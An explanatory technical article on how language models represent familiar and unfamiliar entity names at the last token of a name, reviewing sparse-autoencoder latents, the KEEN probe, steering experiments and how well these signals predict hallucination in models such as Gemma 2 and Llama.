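# Entity familiarity signals at the last token of a name, and how well they predict hallucination

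## What a language model has computed by the last token of a name

An entity familiarity signal is a quantity, computed from a language model's internal activations, that separates the people, places and works the model can recall facts about from ones that are obscure or invented. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and it can produce a fluent continuation whether or not it learned the relevant fact in training. If its activations already differ between familiar and unfamiliar names when it has just read the name, that difference might be used to predict a wrong answer before the model writes it.

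A language model asked for a basketball player's date of birth may answer correctly, as one would expect for Michael Jordan. It may decline because it lacks the information, which is a knowledge refusal and involves different machinery from refusing a harmful request. Or it may confabulate, giving a plausible date for a non-existent player in the same assured tone it uses for Jordan. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, includes a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. A chat version of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, gave a knowledge refusal about Brown, but confabulated after the researchers altered its activations. Hallucination is a broader term for any false statement that the model presents as fact, so it includes both an invented birthday for Brown and a wrong date in an answer about Jordan.

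### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for the older GPT models). The tokenizer often splits a name into several tokens. The GPT-2 tokenizer cuts Napoleon into "N", "ap" and "oleon" (Gottesman and Geva, 2024, *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*). The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023).

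The last of these pieces, "oleon" or "nea", is the final entity token, and it is the first position where the model has the whole name. A mask limits each position to itself and the positions before it, so at "Men" the model has only "Pietro Men", which could still turn into many surnames. The final prompt token is the last token of the whole question, and by then the model has also processed what is being asked. Much of the evidence often cited for familiarity signals comes from that token or another late one, so it does not necessarily apply to the final entity token.

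At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that typically runs to a few thousand entries, and a stack of layers updates it. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to the current one, through several units called heads that work in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at that one position without looking at any other. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

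$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. The running sum $x_i^{\ell}$ is called the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers can read or change the vector at any layer. After the top layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

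### How a model recalls a fact about a known name

The best evidence about what the last token of a name holds comes from experiments on simple factual completions. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts about landmarks, people and other subjects, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran each prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the name's tokens, which tends to make the answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector to its value from the normal run. If restoring it brings back the answer "Seattle", the vector carries information that the answer depends on.

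Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just the vector at the final entity token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The strongest MLP contribution at that token recovered 6.6 points, while attention there recovered only 1.6. The effect at the name was a new finding, whereas strong effects right before the answer were expected because everything has to pass through that point. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers work as a lookup table that takes in a vector encoding the subject and outputs stored properties of the subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

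Geva and colleagues looked at what the lookup puts there. Working with GPT-2 and GPT-J, they translated the vector at the final entity token into vocabulary terms and listed the 50 tokens it favoured most. For the quarterback Joe Montana the GPT-J list included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". To score this across many names, they counted how many of the 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share climbed through the layers to nearly half at the final entity token, well above the other positions they checked. When they zeroed the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that token in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention cost less than 30 per cent. (The translation into vocabulary terms is only approximate, as they concede, and least reliable in the early layers.)

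When a name comes before the question in a prompt, the causal mask prevents the name's tokens from attending to the question. The vector at "Montana" therefore cannot depend on the question, so the model has to load a broad set of attributes there and select one later. Geva and colleagues located that later step by blocking attention from the final prompt token to chosen parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, and did so at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention update at the final prompt token had the eventual answer as its top-ranked word. The answer ranked around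 1,000th on average in the name's vector at those points, so the attention heads were selecting one attribute from many.

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts by the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a more detailed account of a narrower task. The team asked Pythia 2.8B, a small open research model, for the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone settles the sport, so the model has to combine them. In the first two layers, attention brings the first name's vector to the surname's position, where both names are represented but the sport is still hard to read off. The next five MLPs turn the pair into a representation of a particular athlete, and by the last of them a simple readout got the sport right about 90 per cent of the time. One attention head in layer 16,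 with help from a few others, then moves the sport to the end of the prompt. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout built from that head's own weights, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. The lookup also worked, slightly less well, on the name alone.

Ferrando and colleagues later found a similar circuit in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the models they then searched for familiarity signals. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the gathering of subject information at the final entity token as the "canonical picture".

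Recent work still locates the attributes at the last token of the name, but finds that the component that puts them there varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier experiments on a wider range of models. GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B relied on early MLPs, as in the earlier results. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs at the same token. Findings about where the attributes appear may therefore generalize across model families more reliably than findings about which component puts them there.

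Recent evidence also weakens the idea that layers work in a tidy sequence. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took 2,000 facts that each of two newer models gets right and froze the vectors at the name after a given layer, so that later layers could not develop them further. On average, the model still answered correctly when they froze the name after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, which is early and agrees with the older work. But no single layer was enough, and for about four facts in five they could find a second, deeper set of layers that was also sufficient. In another test, they gave the upper layers only the finished vectors and filled the lower layers with those of a different entity. The models then failed to give the right answer for 44.5 per cent of the facts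 in Llama and 56 per cent in Qwen3. For many facts, the model evidently uses information about the entity from several depths, which has some bearing on methods that read a signal from one layer.

The vector at the last token of a name also depends on the text before the name. For example, the club Cristiano Ronaldo played for depends on the year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, put a year at the start of such prompts in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then moved the vector at the final entity token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another. The prediction shifted toward the answer for the first year. This effect was mostly specific to the entity, since a generic "year" component estimated from other names recovered at most about a quarter of it. Information about the year also reached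 the final prompt token without passing through the name. An athlete's sport hardly depends on context, which may be why the Google DeepMind team could do without any. Other facts do depend on context, so a description of any measurement at the last token of a name should include the text before it.

### Where an unknown name breaks the chain

Nearly all of these experiments used only facts that the model got right, so their results describe successful recall. We can only partly infer from them how the model processes the name Wilson Brown.

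With an unfamiliar name such as "Wilson Brown", the model should still merge the tokens as usual, since attention can bring "Wilson" to "Brown" as easily as "Michael" to "Jordan". The lookup fails because training never tied this pair of tokens to a team or a date of birth. The MLPs therefore have nothing specific to add, though they may well add something generic, such as what the name suggests about nationality. A question about sport still raises the probability of words for sports, and the model has to produce some next word, so it can name the right sport by chance. Among a thousand athletes the model did not know, random guessing among three sports would get about 333 right. The Google DeepMind team reduced such cases when choosing its athletes by requiring more than 50 per cent confidence in the correct sport. Lucky guesses also contaminate any experiment that sorts names into known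 and unknown by checking the model's answers.

Ferrando and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2024), who trace non-factual answers to one of two failures. Either the early MLPs enrich the name too little, or the upper layers fail to extract the right attribute. A measurement at the final entity token is well suited to detecting poor enrichment but not failed extraction, which happens later and can affect a famous name whose vector looks normal. The two failures are not wholly independent, because the heads that extract attributes also attend less to unknown names.

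If a model retrieves nothing about a name, a classifier could learn to recognize this even if the model had no mechanism for detecting it, because the vector at "Brown" would lack what the vector at "Jordan" has. A stronger finding would be a direction in the residual stream that becomes active *because* a name is unfamiliar, and that later layers respond to.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and AUROC

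A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe does little more than take a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Gottesman and Geva used

$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is an average of normalised vectors from three neighbouring layers at the final entity token, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Their target was the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly: for George Washington and the model Pythia 12B, this was 0.67 over 12 questions. A probe that hits its target shows that the information is present in the vector. Whether the model makes any use of it is a further matter.

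With a probe, the researcher decides in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, gets no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues used, the encoder multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a threshold:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(x W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

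In this formula $\theta$ stands for the thresholds, one for each dictionary entry. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so with a threshold of 2 an input of 1.5 gives 0 and an input of 3 gives 3. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each entry $j$ of the dictionary, called a latent, has a fixed direction $d_j$ and an activation $a_j(x)$ that changes with the text. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the number of latents active at once. In a hypothetical example, the vector at "Jordan" might be reconstructed as 4 times a "basketball" direction plus 2 times a "first name Michael" direction, with thousands of other latents at zero. The direction labels are human interpretations of the texts on which each latent fires. Some latents in Gemma 2 fire mainly on names the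 model can recall facts about, and others mainly on names it cannot.

Steering tests whether a direction does anything. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. For example, Ferrando and colleagues added the direction of an "unknown name" latent during a question about a well-known basketball player, and the model declined to answer. They added it at both the final entity token and the tokens that close the user's instruction, so the result doesn't show whether changing the name token alone would have been enough.

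AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a signal predicts an outcome. It is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In Gemma 2B IT, an earlier chat model from Google, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent that scored 0.732 at separating wrong answers from right ones, which means it ranked about 73 of 100 random pairs correctly. They read the latent at the point in the chat template where the model's turn to reply begins. The result therefore reflects the model's state after the whole question and is not direct evidence about its state at the name.

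These tools bear on three questions about familiarity signals. The first is what the signals measure, since famous names differ from invented ones in frequency and spelling as well as in how many facts the model has stored. The second is whether changing the signals makes a model refuse or confabulate. The third is whether the signals predict errors before the model starts to answer, including errors about people as familiar as Michael Jordan.

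## Finding sparse-autoencoder latents for known and unknown names

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and a sparse autoencoder can break up the vector at each layer into thousands of latents. It isn't clear in advance which latents, if any, respond to familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues searched for them by comparing how often each latent fires on known and unknown names. This first required a large set of names, sorted by what the model can recall about them.

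### Sorting names by what the model can recall

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 movies, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts. Players have a birthplace, birth date and teams as attributes; cities have a country, population, elevation and coordinates; songs have an artist, album, year and genre; and movies have six attributes, including the director, cast and running time. The model completed prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and the researchers compared its answers with Wikidata by fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling.

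They called a name known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if the model got all of them wrong. They dropped names with exactly one right answer. The label therefore depends directly on what a particular model can recall, and only indirectly on how famous the name is. The names in the search come from Wikidata, which lists real things, so the unknown ones belong to real but obscure entities. Made-up names such as Wilson Brown appear in the demonstrations.

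Half of the names went into a training set for the search, 10 per cent into a validation set and 40 per cent into a test set.

### Scoring every latent

Ferrando and colleagues ran the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have had no chat training, and read the residual stream at the final entity token. They passed the vector from each layer through Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. For latent $j$ in layer $\ell$ they then computed the share of known names on which it fires, $f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j}$, and the same share for unknown names. The separation score is the difference:

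$$s^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}, \qquad s^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j} - f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j}$$

A latent that fires on every unknown name and no known names has an unknown score of 1, and one that fires equally often on both has a score of 0. Any activation above zero counts as firing, so the score doesn't depend on how strongly a latent fires.

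A high score on movies alone might come from a latent for something peculiar to movie titles. To find general latents, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for each entity type $t$ and ranked each latent by its worst result:

$$\text{unknown entity latent} = \arg\max_{\ell,j}\; \min_{t}\; s^{\text{unknown},t}_{\ell,j}$$

The known entity latent is chosen in the same way, using the known scores. Latents that fire on more than 2 per cent of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, were removed before either was chosen, because they respond to much more than names.

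An invented example shows how the rules work together. Suppose only three latents are candidates for the unknown entity latent. Each cell gives the share of unknown names on which the latent fires minus the share of known names on which it fires.

| Invented latent | Players | Movies | Cities | Songs | Worst score | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
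| B | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| C | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.55 | 6% |

Latent C has the highest minimum score across entity types, but the filter removes it because it fires on 6 per cent of random tokens. It may respond to rare words of any kind. Of the remaining two, latent B is selected because its minimum score is higher than latent A's. A has a higher average (0.56 against 0.46) and separates known from unknown players very well, but it barely separates known from unknown cities.

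### What the search found in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando and colleagues report that, for all four entity types, the best latents in Gemma 2 2B separate known from unknown names poorly in the first layers. The separation improves up to about layer 9 and then levels off. The worst-case score of each layer's best latent also rises towards the middle of the model, so the middle layers have latents that work across all four types, while those in early layers are weaker and more specialised. The pattern is similar in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, for which they used a separate collection of sparse autoencoders called Llama Scope.

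The profile fits the account of factual recall in which early MLPs fill in a name's attributes and later layers select one of them. It is weaker evidence about which layer first distinguishes unfamiliar names from familiar ones, because each layer has its own autoencoder. A layer can score low because its autoencoder lacks a suitable latent, even when the information is present in the vector.

The two winners in Gemma 2 2B are latent 7957 at layer 13, for known names, and latent 11898 at layer 15, for unknown names. (The layer 15 vector is the one that enters layer 15, and the Gemma Scope release labels it as the output of layer 14.) Ferrando and colleagues illustrate them with pairs of names:

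- "LeBron James" activates the known entity latent and "Wilson Brown" the unknown one.
- "San Francisco" pairs with "Anthon", an unrecognised city.
- The movie "12 Angry Men" pairs with "20 Angry Men".
- The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" pairs with "Turquoise Submarine".

The last two pairs are the most informative because both names in each pair end in the same word. Any difference at the final entity token must therefore come from information that attention moved there from earlier in the name. A latent that responded only to the token "Submarine" could not distinguish the two songs. "Michael Jordan" and its unknown partner, "Michael Joordan", are a less clean comparison because the misspelling also changes the tokens.

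Ferrando and colleagues also looked at the latents' activations on sentences about companies, apps, landmarks and invented fantasy places, entity types they had not used in the search. They took these activations as a sign that the latents are general.

Ferrando and colleagues plot the two latents' separation scores but don't tabulate them. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the published latents on 800 names from the original test set, which had not been used to select the latents. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and kept the original labels. At the final entity token, the average AUROC for separating known from unknown names was 0.874 for the known entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown entity latent.

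If one knows only whether a latent fired, its AUROC is $(1 + s)/2$, where $s$ is its separation score. A latent would therefore need a separation score of 0.75 to reach an AUROC of 0.874 from firing alone, and a score of 0.49 to reach 0.745. The latent for unknown names gets most of the attention because of its link to refusal, but it is the weaker detector of the two and ranks about a quarter of the pairs of known and unknown names in the wrong order.

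The "unknown" latent's response also varies a good deal among names with the same label. Che and Li recorded the latent's value before the autoencoder applies its threshold, on 400 questions about unknown names. The median was 4.8, and the middle half of the values lay between 1.5 and 8.5. The highest was 31.7 and the lowest was −8, which is far too low for the latent to fire, so it does not fire on some unknown names.

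### Songs released after the training cutoff

The labels depend on the model's answers, so Ferrando and colleagues added a check that doesn't depend on those answers. They collected the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which they put at August 2024, so the models should have learned nothing about these songs. The table shows the share of titles on which each latent fired and how often it fires on tokens of ordinary web text.

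| Model | Known latent, new songs | Unknown latent, new songs | Known latent, web text | Unknown latent, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | 0.2% | 2.6% |

All three models show the expected pattern, and in Gemma 2 2B the unknown latent fires about nine times as often as the known one. In web text, both latents rarely fire outside names, although Llama's unknown latent is less selective than the others.

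In Gemma 2 2B, the two latents together fire on at most 59 per cent of the new titles, so at least 41 per cent activate neither. The absence of an "unknown" signal is therefore poor evidence that the model knows a song. The known latent fired on 22 per cent of titles in Gemma 2 9B, and some of these may share a name with an older song. A new song called "Hello", for example, has the same title as famous older ones, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the titles may overlap with the training data. They don't list rates for older, familiar songs, which would have been the natural comparison.

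### Weak points in the labels and the selection

Ferrando and colleagues concede that the labels are distorted by lucky guesses and by the opposite error, where a model has learned a lot about a city but doesn't get its population or elevation right. They aimed only for a reasonable division of the names.

Requiring at least two correct attributes is a more lenient test for movies, which have six attributes, than for players, who have three. Suppose, for illustration, that a model knows nothing about a name and guesses each attribute independently with a 10 per cent chance of success. It would get at least two right about 11 per cent of the time for a movie and about 3 per cent of the time for a player. Some attributes are also easier to guess than others. A genre is much easier than a running time, and a city's country can often be guessed from its name.

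Random labelling errors put some names in the wrong group, which makes a good latent look worse than it is. Systematic errors are more troublesome. If the model tends to guess correctly for a certain type of name, the known group will include too many names of that type, and the search may favour a latent that responds to them.

The search also picks the best of more than 300,000 latents, assuming that each of the 26 layers has a dictionary large enough to include a latent numbered 11898. Some of these will score well by luck, though a rough calculation suggests that luck matters little here. Suppose the training set has 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown names of each type. Among 300,000 latents with no real preference, the highest separation score on one entity type would be about 0.10. If each latent were scored by its worst result over four types, the highest score would be only about 0.04.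 The test on 800 held-out names by Che and Li supports this, since a latent chosen by luck would have had an AUROC near 0.5.

This kind of held-out test does not rule out a shared bias. The test names come from the same database and were labelled the same way, so a latent that responds to another difference between the groups, such as the spelling of the names, would also pass.

Dropping the names in the middle is in my view the most consequential choice, since it decides what the scores can be used for.

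The separation scores describe names at the two ends of a range, known and unknown. If the model had a 30 per cent chance of getting each of a player's three attributes right, the rule would drop this half-known player 44 per cent of the time, label him unknown 34 per cent of the time and label him known 22 per cent of the time. People ask about many half-known names, and the separation scores don't show how the latents behave on them.

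### Other autoencoders, newer models and ordinary probes

Later researchers have found similar latents using different labels and autoencoders. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, applied the same firing-rate comparison to the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, again at the last token of the name. Their known names came from a corpus that probably overlaps with the training data, and their unknown names were synthetic, such as "Jaime Vasquez". They kept every latent with a score above 0.4 or below −0.4.

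To make a model forget a person, they retrained it until the person's name suppressed the known latents and activated the unknown ones. In Llama, accuracy on questions about 100 such people fell from 81.1 to 46.8 per cent, while accuracy on other knowledge hardly changed. The latents they selected are evidently connected with recall, although retraining can alter much else in the vector. They studied only people and did not sort the names by checking what the model could answer.

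In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model about ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The search used a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents instead of applying a threshold. The signal again peaked in the middle layers. The best single latent, at layer 31, separated known from unknown names across entity types with an AUROC of 0.814.

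Vicentino also trained a logistic regression probe at layer 32, which reached 0.887. The 95 per cent intervals overlap (0.731 to 0.898 for the latent and 0.823 to 0.941 for the probe), and Vicentino treats the two as statistically indistinguishable. The intervals are wide enough that the probe could still be better, which would not be surprising, because a probe can draw on every entry of the vector while a latent gives a single fixed reading of it.

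In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 questions about fabricated entities and 50 about real ones. A latent in layer 22 fired on 88 per cent of the fabricated names and none of the real ones. A linear probe did better, with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, but it read the final prompt token and so could use information from the whole question.

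That latent would have a separation score of 0.88 by Ferrando and colleagues' measure, well above what the test on Wikidata names implies for latent 11898. The difference is probably because obscure real names are harder to tell from known ones than fabricated names are. The fabricated names include obvious inventions such as Norlandia, and Galeone and colleagues could classify 83 per cent of the cases correctly from the size of the name's input embedding alone, before any layer had run.

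The comparison also shows that more than one direction can separate real from fabricated entities. Galeone and colleagues built two directions by different methods, and each separated the two kinds of entity almost perfectly at the final prompt token. The directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.11. Several latents may also make the distinction, since the one in layer 22 differs from the one that Ferrando and colleagues selected in the same model family. Che and Li also cite Paulo and Belrose (2026), who found that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. Latent 11898 is thus one of several usable readouts of unfamiliarity, and another training run might not have produced it.

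## Probes that estimate how much a model knows about an entity

Ferrando and colleagues sorted names into known and unknown and dropped the ones in between. Gottesman and Geva trained a probe called KEEN on a graded target instead, which lets it cover partly known names. KEEN estimates the share of questions about an entity that a model would answer correctly, using only the vectors the model computes while reading the name.

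### How KEEN turns a name into a score

The prompt is "This document describes" followed by the name. It contains no question, and the model generates nothing. The three layers that KEEN averages at the final entity token lie about three quarters of the way up the model. Before averaging, Gottesman and Geva scale each entry relative to its values for other names. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the squared error of the score $\sigma(\theta \cdot z)$:

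$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \left(y - \sigma(\theta \cdot z)\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is the model's average accuracy on questions about the entity. For George Washington, Pythia 12B's average accuracy is 0.67. If the weighted sum $\theta \cdot z$ were 0.7, the sigmoid would turn it into a score of 0.67, and the error would be almost zero. A weighted sum of −1 would give a score of 0.27 and a squared error of 0.16. Without the sigmoid, the scores fell in a narrow range around 0.5.

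The exact choice of layers matters little. In LLaMA 2 7B and Pythia 12B, the last three layers worked about as well as the chosen ones, and averaging over several layers worked no better than using one. Only the first three layers were clearly worse.

The questions concern 3,472 entities from PopQA, an existing question set. Gottesman and Geva generated about 5.3 questions per entity from Wikidata, with templates for 42 relations such as director, birthplace and record label. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted form of the right answer for at least one wording of the question. They split the data by entity, with 2,223 for training, 555 for validation and 694 for testing, so the probe met every test entity for the first time. (One template looks like a slip: the question listed for place of death asks where the person was born. If they used it as printed, about a tenth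 of the entities got one bad question.)

### How closely the scores follow accuracy

The table gives the correlation between each predictor and the model's accuracy on the test entities. The attention and MLP columns come from similar probes at the same token, each trained only on what that part of the last layer adds. Page views are for the entity's Wikipedia article.

| Model | KEEN | Attention output | MLP output | Page views |
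|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

KEEN's scores have a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so they account for about 41 per cent of the variance in accuracy between entities. That makes them useful for sorting a long list of names but much less useful for judging a single one. In LLaMA 2 7B the mean squared error was 0.051, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.23, so an entity with a score of 0.5 could easily have an accuracy of 0.3 or 0.7. If scores and accuracies were both roughly bell-shaped, KEEN would put two random entities in the right order about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 59 per cent for page views.

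Some of the remaining variance is noise in the target. If a model could answer half of all possible questions about a singer, its measured accuracy on five random ones would typically be off by 22 percentage points, and no probe could predict that error. KEEN's scores are also systematically too high for entities the model knows little about and too low for those it knows best.

Gottesman and Geva trained a second set of probes to predict a generated biography's FActScore, the share of its claims that the person's Wikipedia page supports. For example, Pythia 12B's biography of Washington contained 35 claims and scored 0.74. For people not in the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. The correlations for page views were 0.36 and 0.37.

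These figures are less certain than those for questions. The p-values listed for Vicuna imply a test set of only about 40 people. At that size, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.81. The attention probe did just as well, at 0.77 and 0.65.

Raw page views are also a weak baseline, because a few very famous people have enormous counts and the correlation measures only linear relationships. When popularity was measured with a thresholded logarithm of the counts, its correlation reached 0.65 for Vicuna's biographies, almost as high as KEEN's. Gottesman and Geva report that KEEN outperformed this stronger baseline in every other setting, so its advantage over popularity is better established for question answering than for biographies.

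A probe trained only on the short questions also predicted the factuality of biographies, with correlations of 0.60 for Pythia and 0.62 for Vicuna. The two datasets shared just one person, so the probe had not simply memorised names. (The paper gives 500 people as the size of this test, but its p-values for the Vicuna probes again fit about 40.)

### What the probe picks up

Gottesman and Geva built a version of KEEN that takes vocabulary scores as input, to see which features the probe relies on. They multiplied the vector at the name by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, much as Geva and colleagues had done for Joe Montana. This gives one score for each of the 30,000 to 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the probe learns a weight for each. In all six models, this version's correlation with question-answering accuracy was within 0.01 of the original's. With only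 the 50 most influential tokens, the correlation was still between 0.48 and 0.64.

In Pythia 12B, tokens that raised the score included "Players", "Senator" and "nationality", while "circadian", "lys" and "16" lowered it. In Vicuna 13B, "athlet", "kick" and "Movie" raised it. The tokens that lower the score are often numbers, abbreviations and fragments of words. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the vector at a little-known name contains less information and so promotes less meaningful tokens. This would be consistent with the model retrieving almost no information about the name.

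However, many of the positive tokens name a kind of entity. Vicuna scored well above its average of 0.45 on questions about the films with high "Movie" values, with 0.63 for *Iron Man 3* and 0.88 for *Friday the 13th Part 2*. More than half of the entities in the dataset have a question about genre, which is easier to guess than a person's mother or alma mater. A probe could therefore do fairly well by recognising that a name belongs to a film, without measuring how much the model knows about that film. Correlations within films alone, or within politicians alone, would show how well KEEN predicts accuracy when the kind of entity doesn't vary.

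### Low scores and hedged answers

Models sometimes decline to answer or ask for more information. Gottesman and Geva counted these hedged answers in Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B by looking for phrases such as "I don't know" and "clarify your question". They grouped entities by the share of questions on which the model hedged, from almost none up to half. KEEN scores were lower for entities on which the model hedged more often. Gottesman and Geva infer that hedging may depend on features at the name similar to those the probe uses.

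The correlation only weakly supports that inference. A response of "I'm not sure" doesn't contain the correct answer, so hedging itself lowers the accuracy that KEEN was trained to predict. Low scores would therefore correlate somewhat with hedging even if something else, much later in the prompt, caused the model to hedge. Showing that the vector at the name influences hedging requires changing that vector.

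### Training a model on one entity

If KEEN measures stored knowledge, an entity's score should rise when the model learns about it. To test this, Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 test entities. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here less than 0.5 per cent of the model's parameters. They did not retrain the probe. On average, accuracy on the entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18.

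The agreement is encouraging, but the paragraphs also exposed the model to the name many times, and greater familiarity with the name could have raised the score by itself.

The same fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on 256 other entities that Gottesman and Geva checked, as often happens when a model trains on something new. The probe's scores for those entities hardly changed. Either the probe missed a real loss of knowledge, or the knowledge was still in the vectors and the model had stopped expressing it.

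They tested this on a copy fine-tuned on the page about Adil Shamoo. They selected 85 other entities whose accuracy had dropped while their scores had not. Average accuracy on these had gone from 0.50 to 0.24, and the average score from 0.46 to 0.49. They then used patching, which means copying vectors from one place in a computation to another, in two ways:

- In the fine-tuned model, they took the vectors at the name's tokens from one of layers 20 to 23 and inserted them at layer 30, near the top. The information about the entity thus skipped most of the upper layers. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost to its original level.
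- They took the vectors at every token from the same layers of the fine-tuned model and inserted them at layer 30 of the original model, which then produced the answer. Accuracy rose by 0.27, again to about the original level.

A few of the individual results show how uneven the recovery was.

| Entity | Accuracy before → after | Patched within fine-tuned model | Patched into original model | Score before → after |
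|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Deep* | 0.71 → 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| John, King of England | 0.67 → 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Elena Romagnolo | 0.50 → 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| "A Whole New World" | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 → 0.50 |

After fine-tuning, the model answered no questions about *The Deep*, but its middle layers still held enough information to answer as many as before. Gottesman and Geva conclude that the later layers suppress this information.

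The recovery is probably somewhat inflated. A question counted as recovered if patching from *any* of the four source layers produced the right answer, so the patched model had up to four attempts and the ordinary model had one. This may be why accuracy on "A Whole New World" doubled, but extra attempts are unlikely to explain a case like *The Deep*.

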